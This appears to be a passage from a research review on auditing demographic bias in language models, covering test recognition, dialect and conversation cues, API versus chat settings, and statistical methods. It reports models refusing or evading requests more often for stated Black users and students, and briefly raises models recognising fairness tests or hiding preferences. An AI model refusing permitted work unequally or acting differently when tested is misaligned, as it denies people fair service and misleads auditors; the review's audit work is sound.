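The models nearly always recognised the transparent sets in the first row, and they ranked all four candidates equal every time. A tie is a sensible answer for identical applications, and the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Recognition and identical content always occurred together in this experiment, so it can't show which caused the ties, or whether the models were hiding a preference.

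The figures for the disguised sets in the third row depend heavily on how the models were questioned. When given a list of options, the models labelled 70 per cent of these sets as fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74 per cent of the sets with no racial contrast. When the models replied in their own words, their answers mentioned fairness for only 2 per cent of the disguised sets. The disguise therefore probably worked. All the ranking results come from disguised sets, so the models recognising the test is a poor explanation for the lack of gaps in those results.

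Recognition also probably didn't cause the disparities in explanation level. Gupta and colleagues and Weissburg and colleagues used very conspicuous labels, such as "low-income", and the models still simplified their explanations. If recognition made those models more careful, the gaps would have been larger without it.

### From decisions to explanations

The ratings in the hiring test could detect a gap of 0.05 standard deviations. Gupta and colleagues found an income gap of 0.21 in the grade level of explanations, so the hiring test had enough data to detect a gap of that size. The two studies used different tasks and cues.

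Vohra and Ravikiran accepted only whole numbers as answers, so the answers could not differ in wording or detail. Two people can get the same decision with unequal explanations, as sometimes happened in *Beyond Accuracy*. A loan score also isn't written for the applicant, so there is no reason to simplify it for them, whereas a tutor writes for the student, and Weissburg and colleagues told their models to adapt to that student. Finally, the only demographic cue was a name, which is a weak one. The null result is therefore good evidence about short decisions but very little evidence about explanations.

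Free text doesn't always reveal larger gaps, however. Weeber and colleagues gave seven models eight tasks. Writing about political issues produced significant differences between groups in 3 of 18 combinations of cue and attribute, compared with 11 of 18 for yes-or-no judgments about who was at fault in a personal dispute. But they scored only the political stance of the writing, so they would have missed it if the text for one group was plainer or less complete.

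### Stated identity and dialect

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether a penalty for stating an identity also applies to users whose dialect merely suggests it. They had two models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In the stated-identity condition, a short biography introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In the dialect condition, there was no biography, and the instruction was in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singlish or standard English, with standard English representing the White user.

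Gemma refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were White, and users who said they were Singaporean 1.8 points less often. When dialect was the only cue, the Black penalty shrank to 0.6 points, while the advantage for Singlish speakers grew to 3.5 points. Qwen never refused anyone, so its refusal rates showed no gap between groups.

Haq and Saldías's counts suggest that Gemma refused dialect prompts less often because they left out the user's biography. This is a simpler explanation than the "dialect jailbreak" they describe, in which dialect gets past the model's safety training. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright policy refusals. The rest were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. The stated Black profile drew 630 evasions, compared with 116 for AAVE and 95 for standard English with no biography. The White and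 Singaporean biographies drew another 848 between them, so every biography increased evasions, though the Black user's did so most. Only Singlish, with 16, did much better than standard English, and that could be due to the particular sentence, since each dialect was tested with one wording.

The quality scores follow a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Haq and Saldías scored how closely each completion matched the meaning of the original Wikipedia text, with 1 as the maximum. Compared with the White profile, the stated Black profile scored 0.008 lower and the stated Singaporean profile 0.010 lower. With dialect instead of a stated profile, the AAVE speaker scored 0.003 lower and the Singlish speaker 0.007 higher. Relative to the White condition, completions for dialect speakers were slightly more negative in tone than those for the matching stated profiles. Both analyses combine the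 two models, so they can't show whether Gemma and Qwen differ.

Such reversals are common. Tonneau and colleagues compared cues across 14.8 million prompts, with three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice, at least two cues gave Black–White gaps in opposite directions, by more than chance would explain. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with most cues in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. Many of these gaps are small, and the majority isn't necessarily right. Still, if one auditor tests GPT with names and another tests Llama with dialect, a difference between their results may come from the cues rather than the models.

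Dialect can also affect answers without any inference about the speaker. OLMo-2, one of the three models, never inferred that a user writing in AAVE was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps, of up to 8 per cent. It was evidently responding to the wording. Auditors might report such a gap as racial, though it would affect Black users who write in AAVE and not those who write in standard English.

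### Real conversations as the cue

A written-out dialect is still artificial. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The researchers placed each conversation before a new question about medicine, law, government benefits, politics or salary, then compared the answers across the participants' demographic groups. They tested Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion).

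In some of the five subjects, the answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. The average effects were small, and the largest average salary difference was just over $400.

Kearney and colleagues also checked whether the two models favoured the same groups, by estimating each model's bias for or against each group and correlating the two sets of estimates. The correlation was 0.81 for political questions and 0.68 for medical ones, so the models largely favoured the same groups. For legal questions it was −0.52, so a group that got less favourable answers from one model tended to get more favourable ones from the other. The participants and their conversations were the same throughout, so changing the subject of the questions was enough to change whether the models agreed.

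The test's design could explain part of this result. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions separately for each model, picking the ones on which it was least certain, so the two models may have disagreed about law because they answered different legal questions. The design could also explain their agreement, since both models read the same conversations. If one group of participants talked more about religion or illness, for example, both models could have reacted to the topic and appeared to share a bias against the group. The analysis controlled for whether participants had been asked to discuss their values or something controversial, but not for what they actually discussed.

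Weeber and colleagues provide the best comparison of how much the cue and the model each matter. Answers correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 between cues but only at 0.68 to 0.88 between models, so changing the model altered the answers more than changing the cue did. These correlations mostly reflect the models' overall answers, of which gaps between groups are a small part. The gaps themselves were less stable across cues. Real conversation histories produced significant differences in 9 of 24 combinations of task and attribute, and another cue produced the same pattern in only two of those nine. A test with stated identities can therefore be a poor guide to which groups an assistant will treat differently when it has a real conversation history.

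### The model tested and the assistant people use

Auditors also choose how to access the model. Most use an application programming interface (API), without the system prompt, filters and memory of a chat product. A chat product may also route different questions to different models. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health advice, notes that providers don't document all these settings, so researchers can't fully recreate them. Little research has tested whether chat and API answers to health questions differ in ways that matter.

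Researchers have found differences between models tested through an API and the same models used as consumer chatbots. Wang (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users ask benchmark questions from their own accounts. The results differed meaningfully from those of isolated requests because the products personalise their answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models both ways and found lower hostility scores through the API, though one might expect the reverse.

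Demographic gaps have had less attention. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compares chat interfaces with APIs, mentions an audit of dialect bias in Amazon's chatbot Rufus that also tested a replica built on GPT-4o mini.

A difference between chat and API answers doesn't necessarily mean a difference in bias. A system prompt applies to every user, so it may shift the answers for rich and poor students equally and leave the gap unchanged. Memory is more likely to affect the gap because it differs from person to person and can contain the facts that an audit varies.

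The pain-management audit by Young and Matthews shows that answers can change a lot while the gaps between patient groups stay the same. Its larger second study covers 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Some ran with reasoning both on and off, giving 24 configurations. The models assessed pain and decided on opioids in the six emergency cases, and most also answered 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight patients, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, identified by a label or a name.

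None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant when the correction was applied within a single configuration, and in all six the Black patient got the higher pain rating or more opioid treatment. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and in 9 of 238 comparisons they did not rule out a difference of ten percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid.

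The models differed far more from one another. Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose for the White man in 6 per cent of replies, and Llama 3.2 did so in 93 per cent. A less compressed copy of the same Gemma model, run by a commercial service, recommended it in 31 per cent. Turning on reasoning changed average pain ratings by up to half a point.

Young and Matthews conclude that auditors should test each configuration separately, which is clearly right for the quality of care. But these shifts were similar for all patients. The gaps between patients didn't change detectably from one copy of Gemma to the other, and reasoning significantly changed only one gap, in DeepSeek's pain ratings for Black men identified by name. The audit is therefore strong evidence that settings change the answers, but only weak evidence that they change the bias. It has no findings about the models' explanations,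 because Young and Matthews saved the one-sentence reason each model wrote for its answer but didn't analyse it.

They also criticise earlier audits for relying on unversioned endpoints. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a model, and if it has no version number, the provider can replace the model without changing the name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* raises the same problem for chat products, where many updates are unannounced. If two audits of the same model name disagree, they may have tested different models, and an apparent difference between two providers may come from testing them on different dates.

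Young and Matthews limited the problem by collecting all their responses between 5 and 7 November 2026 and recording the time of each. For most of the hosted models, they also fixed which company ran the model and switched off automatic rerouting. People who use a chat product can't do any of this, so a published score may describe a model that their assistant no longer uses.

### When software supplies the label

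Software can tell a model a user's race or income, so explicit cues can matter despite the usual objection that hardly anyone states these things before asking a question. Haq and Saldías report placing their biographies in the system prompt, and they point out that products such as ChatGPT store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. A user who mentioned being Black once could, months later, still be getting the treatment that Gemma gave to the stated profile. Tutoring software could have the same effect even if the student mentions nothing, if the school's records include first language or family income and the software passes them to the model.

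A little evidence suggests that stated profiles resemble real use. According to Weeber and colleagues, Wang compared real users' answers with those that models gave to written user profiles and found the profiles a promising substitute, though the comparison covered only thirteen questions.

The position of the label may also matter. In tests by Weeber and colleagues, a label had a stronger effect in the user's own message than in the system prompt. They suggest that a model may take a user's statement about themselves as a request to tailor the answer. But they also cite an earlier study that found more bias when the label was in the system prompt. Because these findings conflict, an audit in which the student writes "I am a low-income student" may not show how a tutor behaves when it reads the same fact from a database.

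Explicit cues therefore matter most for people whose software passes a demographic label to the model. The audits with stated identities are the relevant ones for them, including those that found gaps in the level of explanations. Tests with names are more relevant to a student whose AI tutor receives only a name, and tests with dialect and real conversations are more relevant to someone who uses an assistant with no profile or memory.

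## How an audit separates shared disparities from model-specific ones

A school that knows which cue its software sends to the model can tell which audits to read, but not whether those audits can compare models. Most auditors set out to show that a bias exists, and a test that does this well may still be poor at measuring how much of the bias the models share.

### The same test for every model

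A fair comparison requires giving every model the same questions, cues and instructions. Weissburg and colleagues couldn't afford this. In one part of their audit, models chose among ready-made explanations for a described student, taken from five collections, but only three of the nine models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) did so for all five. GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for two collections, while o1 Preview and Mistral Large 2 only wrote their own explanations, on 26 subjects. One collection, of simplified news articles, consistently produced the highest bias scores. It made up half of the choosing tasks for GPT-4o mini but only a fifth for GPT-4o, so a simple average could make GPT-4o mini look more biased even if the two models behaved identically.

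Missing answers can also spoil the comparison. In the same study, Llama refused to choose an explanation more than 90 per cent of the time for Black and Native American students, and less than 20 per cent of the time for everyone else. Weissburg and colleagues removed the refusals, so Llama's averages for those two groups come from the few requests it accepted, which may be unusual. It is safer to compare groups only on questions the model answered for both, and to report refusals as a separate disparity. Guey and colleagues reported refusals this way in their dispatch audit.

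The auditor also needs to know how much a gap would change if the test were run again. *Language, Caste, and Context* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), the first version of *Compounding Disadvantage*, set the temperature to zero, as Weissburg and colleagues did. At that setting, a model picks the most likely next word every time. This makes answers more repeatable, but a slight rewording of the prompt might still have changed an answer, and a single run doesn't show by how much.

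Repeating questions makes an audit's estimate of the average gap more precise, but adding new questions helps more. Suppose a model's true gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1.5 grades, and the gap measured from one pair of answers typically differs from that question's true gap by 2 grades. With 100 questions asked once, the average gap has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of 0.25 grades. Asking each question ten times lowers it to 0.16, while asking 1,000 different questions once, which takes the same number of runs, lowers it to 0.08. A good audit therefore uses many questions and repeats enough of them to measure the random variation between runs.

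An audit needs models from several providers, preferably a large and a small one from each. If the only small model comes from one provider and the only large one from another, nobody can tell whether a difference between them is due to size or to the provider.

Finally, the auditor should decide which groups to compare before seeing the results. Gupta and colleagues sampled 100 student profiles per country and listed those with the highest and lowest scores. Among 100 averages that differ only by chance, the highest and lowest typically lie about five standard deviations apart, so comparing only the extremes produces a large gap even in an unbiased model. A list that pools several models also mixes disparities between students with differences in the models' writing styles. One of the five lowest-scoring profiles across all four models is a White, high-income student at a private college,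 and that score came from GPT-OSS 20B, which writes simply for everyone.

Even comparisons fixed in advance produce false alarms if there are enough of them. The results table in *Compounding Disadvantage* has 208 combinations of model, task and demographic dimension. If none contained a real gap, a 5 per cent threshold would still flag about ten. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00024. A milder one, by Benjamini and Hochberg, keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged results below a chosen level. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and relaxes the threshold at each step.

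### Splitting a gap into three parts

Once every model has taken the same test, the auditor can treat each measured gap as a sum:

gap of model m = shared gap + departure of model m + sampling error

The shared gap is the average gap across the population of models from which the tested ones come. A model's departure is the difference between its true gap and that average. Sampling error would shrink towards zero as the number of questions in the audit grew. Between-model variance is the variance of the departures. If it is zero, all the models have the same gap, and switching models can't change it.

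Suppose an audit has measured the income gaps of four models so precisely that sampling error is negligible. The gaps, invented for this example, are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1 grade levels, where the minus sign means that the fourth model writes slightly harder explanations for low-income students. Their mean, 0.35, is the estimate of the shared gap. The models' departures from that mean are 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.45. Squaring these, adding them and dividing by three gives a between-model variance of 0.097, or a standard deviation of 0.31.

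Someone thinking of switching to a fifth, untested assistant wants to know what its gap might be. A prediction interval gives a range:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of tested models and s is the standard deviation of their gaps. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's departure from the mean, and the 1/k for uncertainty in the mean itself. The multiplier t accounts for estimating s from so few models. For four models and 95 per cent confidence, t is 3.18, so the interval is 0.35 ± 1.11, or about −0.76 to 1.46. The fifth model could have more than twice the largest gap seen in the other four, or a substantial gap in the opposite direction. This assumes gaps follow a bell curve and the fifth model comes from the same population as the others.

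A confidence interval for the mean is narrower, at −0.14 to 0.84, but it gives the plausible range for the average gap across all models, not for the gap in the one model a person uses. With 20 models and the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would shrink to between 0.20 and 0.50, which would establish that a shared gap exists. The prediction interval would still run from −0.32 to 1.02, because testing more models doesn't reduce the differences between them.

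In the example, one of the four models showed no gap. But even if all four had shown one, that would be weak evidence about the rest of the market. If half of all models had no gap, four picked at random would still all have one one time in sixteen. If a fifth of all models had no gap, this would happen 41 per cent of the time. Finding a gap in all four therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only the possibility that more than 53 per cent of models have none. Bringing that limit below 10 per cent would take 29 models, all with a gap. Gupta and colleagues tested only four, so their conclusion that switching offers no meaningful recourse extends to models they didn't test.

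In real audits, sampling error adds to the spread. If each of the four gaps had a standard error of 0.2 grades, about 0.04 of the 0.097 variance would be noise, leaving 0.057 for the departures, or a standard deviation of 0.24. With a standard error of 0.3, noise alone could explain nearly all the spread.

Researchers usually estimate the shared and model-specific parts of a disparity together, with a mixed-effects model. *DEPART* (2026) does this for the performance of multilingual models. Its equation has terms for each language, each model, and each combination of the two. The combination term captures how far one model departs from the general pattern in one language. The equation also lets the effect of fertility, the number of fragments into which a model splits a typical word, differ between models. On reasoning benchmarks, these differences accounted for 12.1 per cent of the variance,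 so a language's fertility didn't affect all the models equally. A demographic audit could use the same equation with income groups in place of languages.

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) scores eight models on a scale of gender bias from −2 to +2. The models' average scores were very similar, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. Changing from direct questions about gender to tasks that reveal it indirectly moved the score by 0.64, nearly six times that standard deviation.

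The same breakdown gives a standard deviation of 0.68 for combinations of model and task. This figure is the spread of all 176 combined averages, so it includes the differences between the 22 tasks, which may be the same for every model. It therefore does not by itself show that the models differ widely on a given task. To measure those differences, the auditor would first have to subtract the task's average and the model's average from each combined average.

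### Why a significant gap in every model isn't an equal gap

Gaps of 0.2 and 1.0 grades, each with a standard error of 0.08, are both clearly significant, although one is five times the other.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measures how strongly models associate Straattaal, an urban youth variety of Dutch, with names linked to a migration background. Every model showed a significant association, but its strength ranged from minimal in Qwen3-30B to strong in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1. Reporting only that all the models were biased would hide this difference, which matters to someone choosing a model.

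Whether a disparity counts as shared can depend on the threshold. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the distribution of outputs differed between income groups using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It ranged from 1.55 for GPT-OSS 20B to 6.79 for GPT-4o. They note this fourfold range but emphasise that all four models exceed 1.5, their cut-off for "very different" distributions.

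Two models don't necessarily differ just because only one has a significant gap between demographic groups. Suppose one model's gap is 0.25 and the other's is 0.15, both with a standard error of 0.10. Only the first gap is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

The right test compares the gaps directly. For several models, the auditor can divide each gap's squared departure from the average by the squared standard error and add up the results. With four models, a sum above 7.8 would be surprising if the true gaps were equal. The four invented gaps give a sum of 29 with a standard error of 0.1, but only 7.25 with a standard error of 0.2. A sum below the threshold doesn't prove the gaps are equal, because an imprecise audit would rarely reach it even if they differed. To claim that two models have practically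 the same gap, the auditor needs an equivalence test on the difference, with a limit such as 0.2 grades.

Pooling the models has a related weakness. Guey and colleagues tested each model separately, then combined all eleven to see whether a cue consistently shifted the priority of a call. A combined shift may come almost entirely from a few models, as it did in the monument scenario. If the test counts each of the 330 replies to one version of a call as a separate observation, its result can also be very precise for these eleven models without supporting any claim about a twelfth, because the sample size for that claim is eleven.

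### Why noise makes models look less alike

Auditors can also compare two models by correlating their gaps across many groups or questions. A high correlation means that the groups with the largest gaps in one model tend to have the largest gaps in the other. Sampling error lowers this figure in a predictable way:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a model's measured gaps that is real rather than noise. Suppose two models have exactly the same gaps, which vary across groups with a standard deviation of 0.2 grades, and the audit measures each gap with a standard error of 0.2. Half the variation in the measured gaps is noise, so each model has a reliability of 0.5. The measured correlation between the two models' gaps will be about 0.5, although the true correlation is 1. A reader could easily mistake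 this for evidence that the models have partly different biases.

Running the audit twice on the same model gives an estimate of how reliable the results are, which limits how strongly they could correlate with another model's. *RupeeBias* tracks how consistently the same groups come out ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 had the most stable ordering of groups in that audit, though its gaps were only moderate. A model with large gaps and an unstable ordering would correlate poorly with any other model, and also with its own results from a second run.

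Gupta and colleagues provide a similar benchmark for single outputs. They measured how often models chose the same difficulty level for the same student, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, kappa was only 0.01 to 0.04. GPT-4o reached only 0.44 with itself when the prompt changed its role from teacher to student, so 0.44 is a fairer standard than 1, but agreement between the two models is very low even by that standard. This low agreement doesn't show that the models have different biases, because kappa counts identical choices. If one model usually picks level 4 and the other level 2, they will rarely match even if both go down one level for every low-income student.

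### What MAB and MDB leave out

Weissburg and colleagues introduced Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) and Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) to put different experiments on one scale. They take the average score for each group in a set, such as income levels, and standardise it:

z = (group average − mean of the group averages) ÷ standard deviation of the group averages

MAB is the mean of the absolute z values, and MDB is the highest z value minus the lowest. Both are supposed to be lower for a fairer model.

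Dividing by the standard deviation is a problem because if every gap between groups doubles, the standard deviation doubles too, and z stays the same. MAB and MDB therefore depend on the groups' relative spacing, but not on how far apart they are. Three invented models illustrate this.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income | High minus low | MAB | MDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
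| Model B | 8.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| Model C | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.12 |

For Model A, the averages differ from their mean by −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and their standard deviation is 0.082, so the z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Model B's differences and standard deviation are both twenty times as large, so its z values are the same. Model C has the smallest gap of the three and the highest MAB.

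With three groups, MAB always lies between 0.82 and 0.94 and MDB between 2.12 and 2.45, unless all the averages are exactly equal. An unbiased model whose averages differ by chance in the second decimal place would score in the same range. With two groups, MAB is always 1 and MDB is always 2. The highest possible MDB also rises from 2 for two groups to 4 for eight, so a difference in MDB between two demographic dimensions partly reflects how many groups each one has.

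This problem applies in full to the results of Weissburg and colleagues, because the formula they give divides by the standard deviation of the group averages, each already averaged over all topics. Models with very different gaps would have scored much the same, so the frontier models' similar scores can't show that their gaps were similar in size. The problem doesn't affect the findings about direction or the significance tests, which use a separate rank-based method. The appendix gives the standard deviation for each set of groups, and multiplying z by it recovers the gap in grade levels.

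*Language, Caste, and Context* describes a different calculation, which takes the standard deviation over individual student profiles. MAB still couldn't exceed 1 under that description, because standardised values have an average square of 1, so their average absolute value can't be more than 1. But Gupta and colleagues report MAB values up to 1.70, and an MDB of exactly 4 for every model in the task of choosing a difficulty level from 1 to 5. These numbers must be in the original units.

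They also seem to measure the spread of scores within a group rather than the distance between groups. Each entry in the appendix names a single group. For GPT-4o's explanations of mathematics problems to Indian students, the highest MAB was nearly the same whether groups were defined by caste (1.60), income (1.70), college (1.62) or gender (1.61). If so, an MDB of 4 means only that the model chose both the easiest and the hardest level at least once for students in the group, and four models could all score 4 without sharing any bias.

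The table in *Compounding Disadvantage* appears to use yet another calculation, although the method section describes standardised scores. Disability has only two groups, so standardised group averages would give every model a MAB of 1, but most of the table's values for disability are below 0.4. One value, 0.38, is half the difference between the two groups' averages of 11.33 and 10.57. The values are therefore probably distances in grade levels, which readers can compare between models. The paper describes their sizes as substantially different in its results and as comparable in its discussion.

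MAB ignores direction even when it is measured in grade levels. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 all have a MAB of 0.14 for disability among Indian profiles. The signs printed beside these scores show that GPT-4o wrote more simply for the disabled students, while the other two wrote less simply for them. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a reader who saw only the three equal scores would conclude that the models shared a bias. Reporting the signed gap in grade levels, with its standard error, would avoid all these problems.

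### Models from the same provider

The prediction interval assumes that the models are independent samples from the market, which is wrong if some of them were developed in related ways. A provider may reuse training data, fine-tuning methods and written policies across its models, and may train a small model on a larger one's answers. If one of these models has an unusually large gap, the others probably do too. Three of the four models that Gupta and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS 20B) come from OpenAI.

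The equation can allow for this by splitting the departure in two:

gap = shared gap + departure of the provider + departure of the model from its provider + sampling error

Suppose that four-fifths of the between-model variance lies between providers. Two models from the same provider then have departures that correlate at 0.8. For estimating the shared gap, n such models are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × 0.8)

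independent ones. Three models are worth 1.15, and adding one from another provider brings the total to about 2.15. An audit of four models would then hold little more information about the market than an audit of two. A 95 per cent prediction interval from two independent models with a standard deviation of 0.31 would extend almost five grades in each direction, so it would exclude hardly any realistic gap.

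The four-fifths figure is an assumption, and providers may well differ less than that. To estimate it, an audit needs at least two models from each of several providers. With three OpenAI models and only Qwen 2.5 from Qwen, an audit can't separate a difference between the providers from one specific to Qwen 2.5.

Related models are still worth testing. Comparing them shows whether a provider's cheaper model has the same bias as its main one, and an updated copy can differ greatly from its parent, as TutorRL did from Qwen. But related models with the same bias don't count as separate confirmations that the whole market shares it.

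### How much agreement to expect from independent models

Agreement between models is evidence of something shared only if it exceeds the agreement expected from unrelated models. A null model is an assumption about how much agreement to expect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the conclusion depends on this assumption, though it examines right and wrong answers to exam questions, not demographic bias. Earlier studies, including one by Kim and colleagues, had found that language models agree more often than their accuracy would predict.

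The simplest null model uses accuracy alone. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their answers are independent, then they should both be right or both be wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For two models that are each right 70 per cent of the time, the simple null model predicts agreement on 58 per cent of questions. But if half the questions are easy and half are hard, each model might get 95 per cent of the easy ones and 45 per cent of the hard ones right. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, and their answers to any given question are still independent, but they now agree on 70.5 per cent of questions. Under the simple null model, the extra 12.5 points would count as evidence that the models are alike, when the difficulty of the questions explains all of it.

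Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. These estimates give the probability that a given model answers a given question correctly. Subtracting that probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) leaves a residual. If two models' residuals correlate positively, the models succeed and fail together more than ability and difficulty can explain.

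They applied this to 72 models on 14,042 questions from the HELM benchmark collection, and to 451 mostly open-weight models on 11,994 harder questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When the null models ignored question difficulty, the tested models' residuals correlated strongly. When the null models included it, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

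The second experiment suggests that the method can miss similarities between models, so this result may not mean that they are largely independent. Nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, so the method estimates it from the models' own results. If all the models are alike and fail the same question, the method classifies the question as hard and no longer counts their shared failure as excess agreement.

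To demonstrate this, Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to behave alike. The forests seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone. As Jo and colleagues added other kinds of model, the correlation among the forests appeared, although the forests' answers hadn't changed. OpenAI's models in HELM also seemed independent of one another when analysed alone, and correlated once the analysis included models from other companies.

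Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any pattern of agreement, so using a more complicated one doesn't solve the problem. When they let each AI model have up to 64 separate abilities, the remaining correlations fell towards zero in both collections. An auditor therefore can't tell from the data alone which null model is right, and has to decide, from some theory of how models behave, which causes of agreement to treat as ordinary. The auditor then has to check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

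When the conclusions differ, the pattern of results may show why. With two abilities per model, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which seemed to reflect who built the models and which family they came from rather than skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share something beyond difficulty. They leave the question open for HELM, because its models may be too similar to reveal what they share.

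### From exam questions to demographic gaps

Requests differ in how much room they leave for unequal treatment. A request to explain electricity leaves much more than a question with a one-line answer. Two models with unrelated causes of bias would therefore both show larger gaps on open requests than on one-line answers, and their gaps would correlate across requests. The dispatch audit has this pattern, since all eleven models treated the groups almost equally when a call described violence in progress. An auditor should subtract the average gap on each request, or compare only requests that leave similar room, before taking a correlation as evidence of a common bias.

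Models can also agree because of the instructions they are given. When a prompt asks for a tailored answer but supplies only a demographic label, all models that follow instructions have a common reason to react to that label. Excess agreement would be smaller when measured against a null model that allows for this than against one that assumes each model is equally likely to lean either way. Even with equal chances, four models would all lean the same way in one comparison in eight.

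How much of the overlap in failures to subtract depends on what the auditor wants to know. A researcher looking for a common cause in training should remove the effects of the request and the instructions, but an audit meant to help a student decide whether to switch should keep them. If two assistants each fail 20 of 100 low-income students independently, both will fail about four of the same students. Suppose instead that half the students ask easy questions, on which each assistant fails 5 per cent of the time, and half ask hard ones, on which each fails 35 per cent of the time. Each assistant still fails 20 students, but both now fail about six of the same students. Switching doesn't help the two extra students, even though the increase isn't evidence of a common bias.

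When two assistants fail the same low-income students, that overlap isn't evidence of a demographic disparity, because assistants also fail high-income students on hard questions. The auditor would need to compare how often both assistants fail students in each group on the same questions. If both fail six low-income students but only two high-income students, switching assistants helps the low-income group less.

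The estimate of the shared gap depends on which models an audit includes. Suppose an audit covers three models from one provider, with gaps of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 grades. The shared gap appears to be 0.55, and the departures of 0.05, 0 and −0.05 look like minor random differences. Adding three models from other providers, with gaps of 0.10, 0 and −0.05, lowers the estimate to 0.28. The first three models are now well above it, by 0.32, 0.27 and 0.22. Most of the bias that seemed common to language models in general now appears specific to one provider.

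Explanations are harder to analyse this way than exam answers. Jo and colleagues suggest converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning or style, then testing whether those numbers are independent across models. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows what a suitable null model for free text would be. Reading level avoids part of this difficulty because it reduces each explanation to a single grade level. Auditors can therefore already estimate the shared gaps in reading level and each model's departures from them. No accepted baseline exists for questions about the text itself, such as whether two assistants leave out the same step of a calculation for the same student.

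## Why separately built models might have the same bias

An audit can find the same gap in several models without revealing its cause, and whether switching helps depends on that cause. If the gap comes from something every provider does, even an assistant that nobody has tested probably has it. A rival's assistant may be free of the gap if one provider's choices caused it.

Providers build models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the model first learns to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favor the kinds of answer that human or automated judges prefer (preference training). There are four main possible explanations for why models end up alike, and they predict different patterns.

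| Cause | Size | Family | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping web text | Even small models have the bias | Families differ little | Every provider's base models have it before post-training |
| Similar preference training | Size matters little | Copies of one base model can acquire different biases | Providers with similar preference data end up alike |
| Convergence with capability | Large models agree more than small ones | Family matters less as models improve | The best models agree, whoever made them |
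| Training on other models' outputs | A small model resembles the larger one it learned from | Resemblance can cross families | Two providers agree if one learned from the other, or both from a third |

### What sharing components does

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same data or the same underlying model will fail the same people more often. They measure this with a ratio:

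homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

Suppose two systems each fail 20 per cent of people, and both fail the same 12 per cent of all people. By chance, they would both fail 4 per cent. Homogenisation is the actual overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance, so here it is 3. A value of 1 means the overlap is what chance would produce.

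To test the effect of sharing training data, researchers trained simple classifiers on German loan contracts and US census records. For example, one census classifier predicted whether a person had a job, and another predicted whether the same person had health insurance. The classifiers learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same population. Sharing the records generally raised homogenisation but left error rates nearly identical, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change.

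There were exceptions, and the two conditions converged as the samples grew, because two large samples from the same population contain much the same patterns. If this is also true of language models, two companies that sample the same web could build similar models without sharing any documents.

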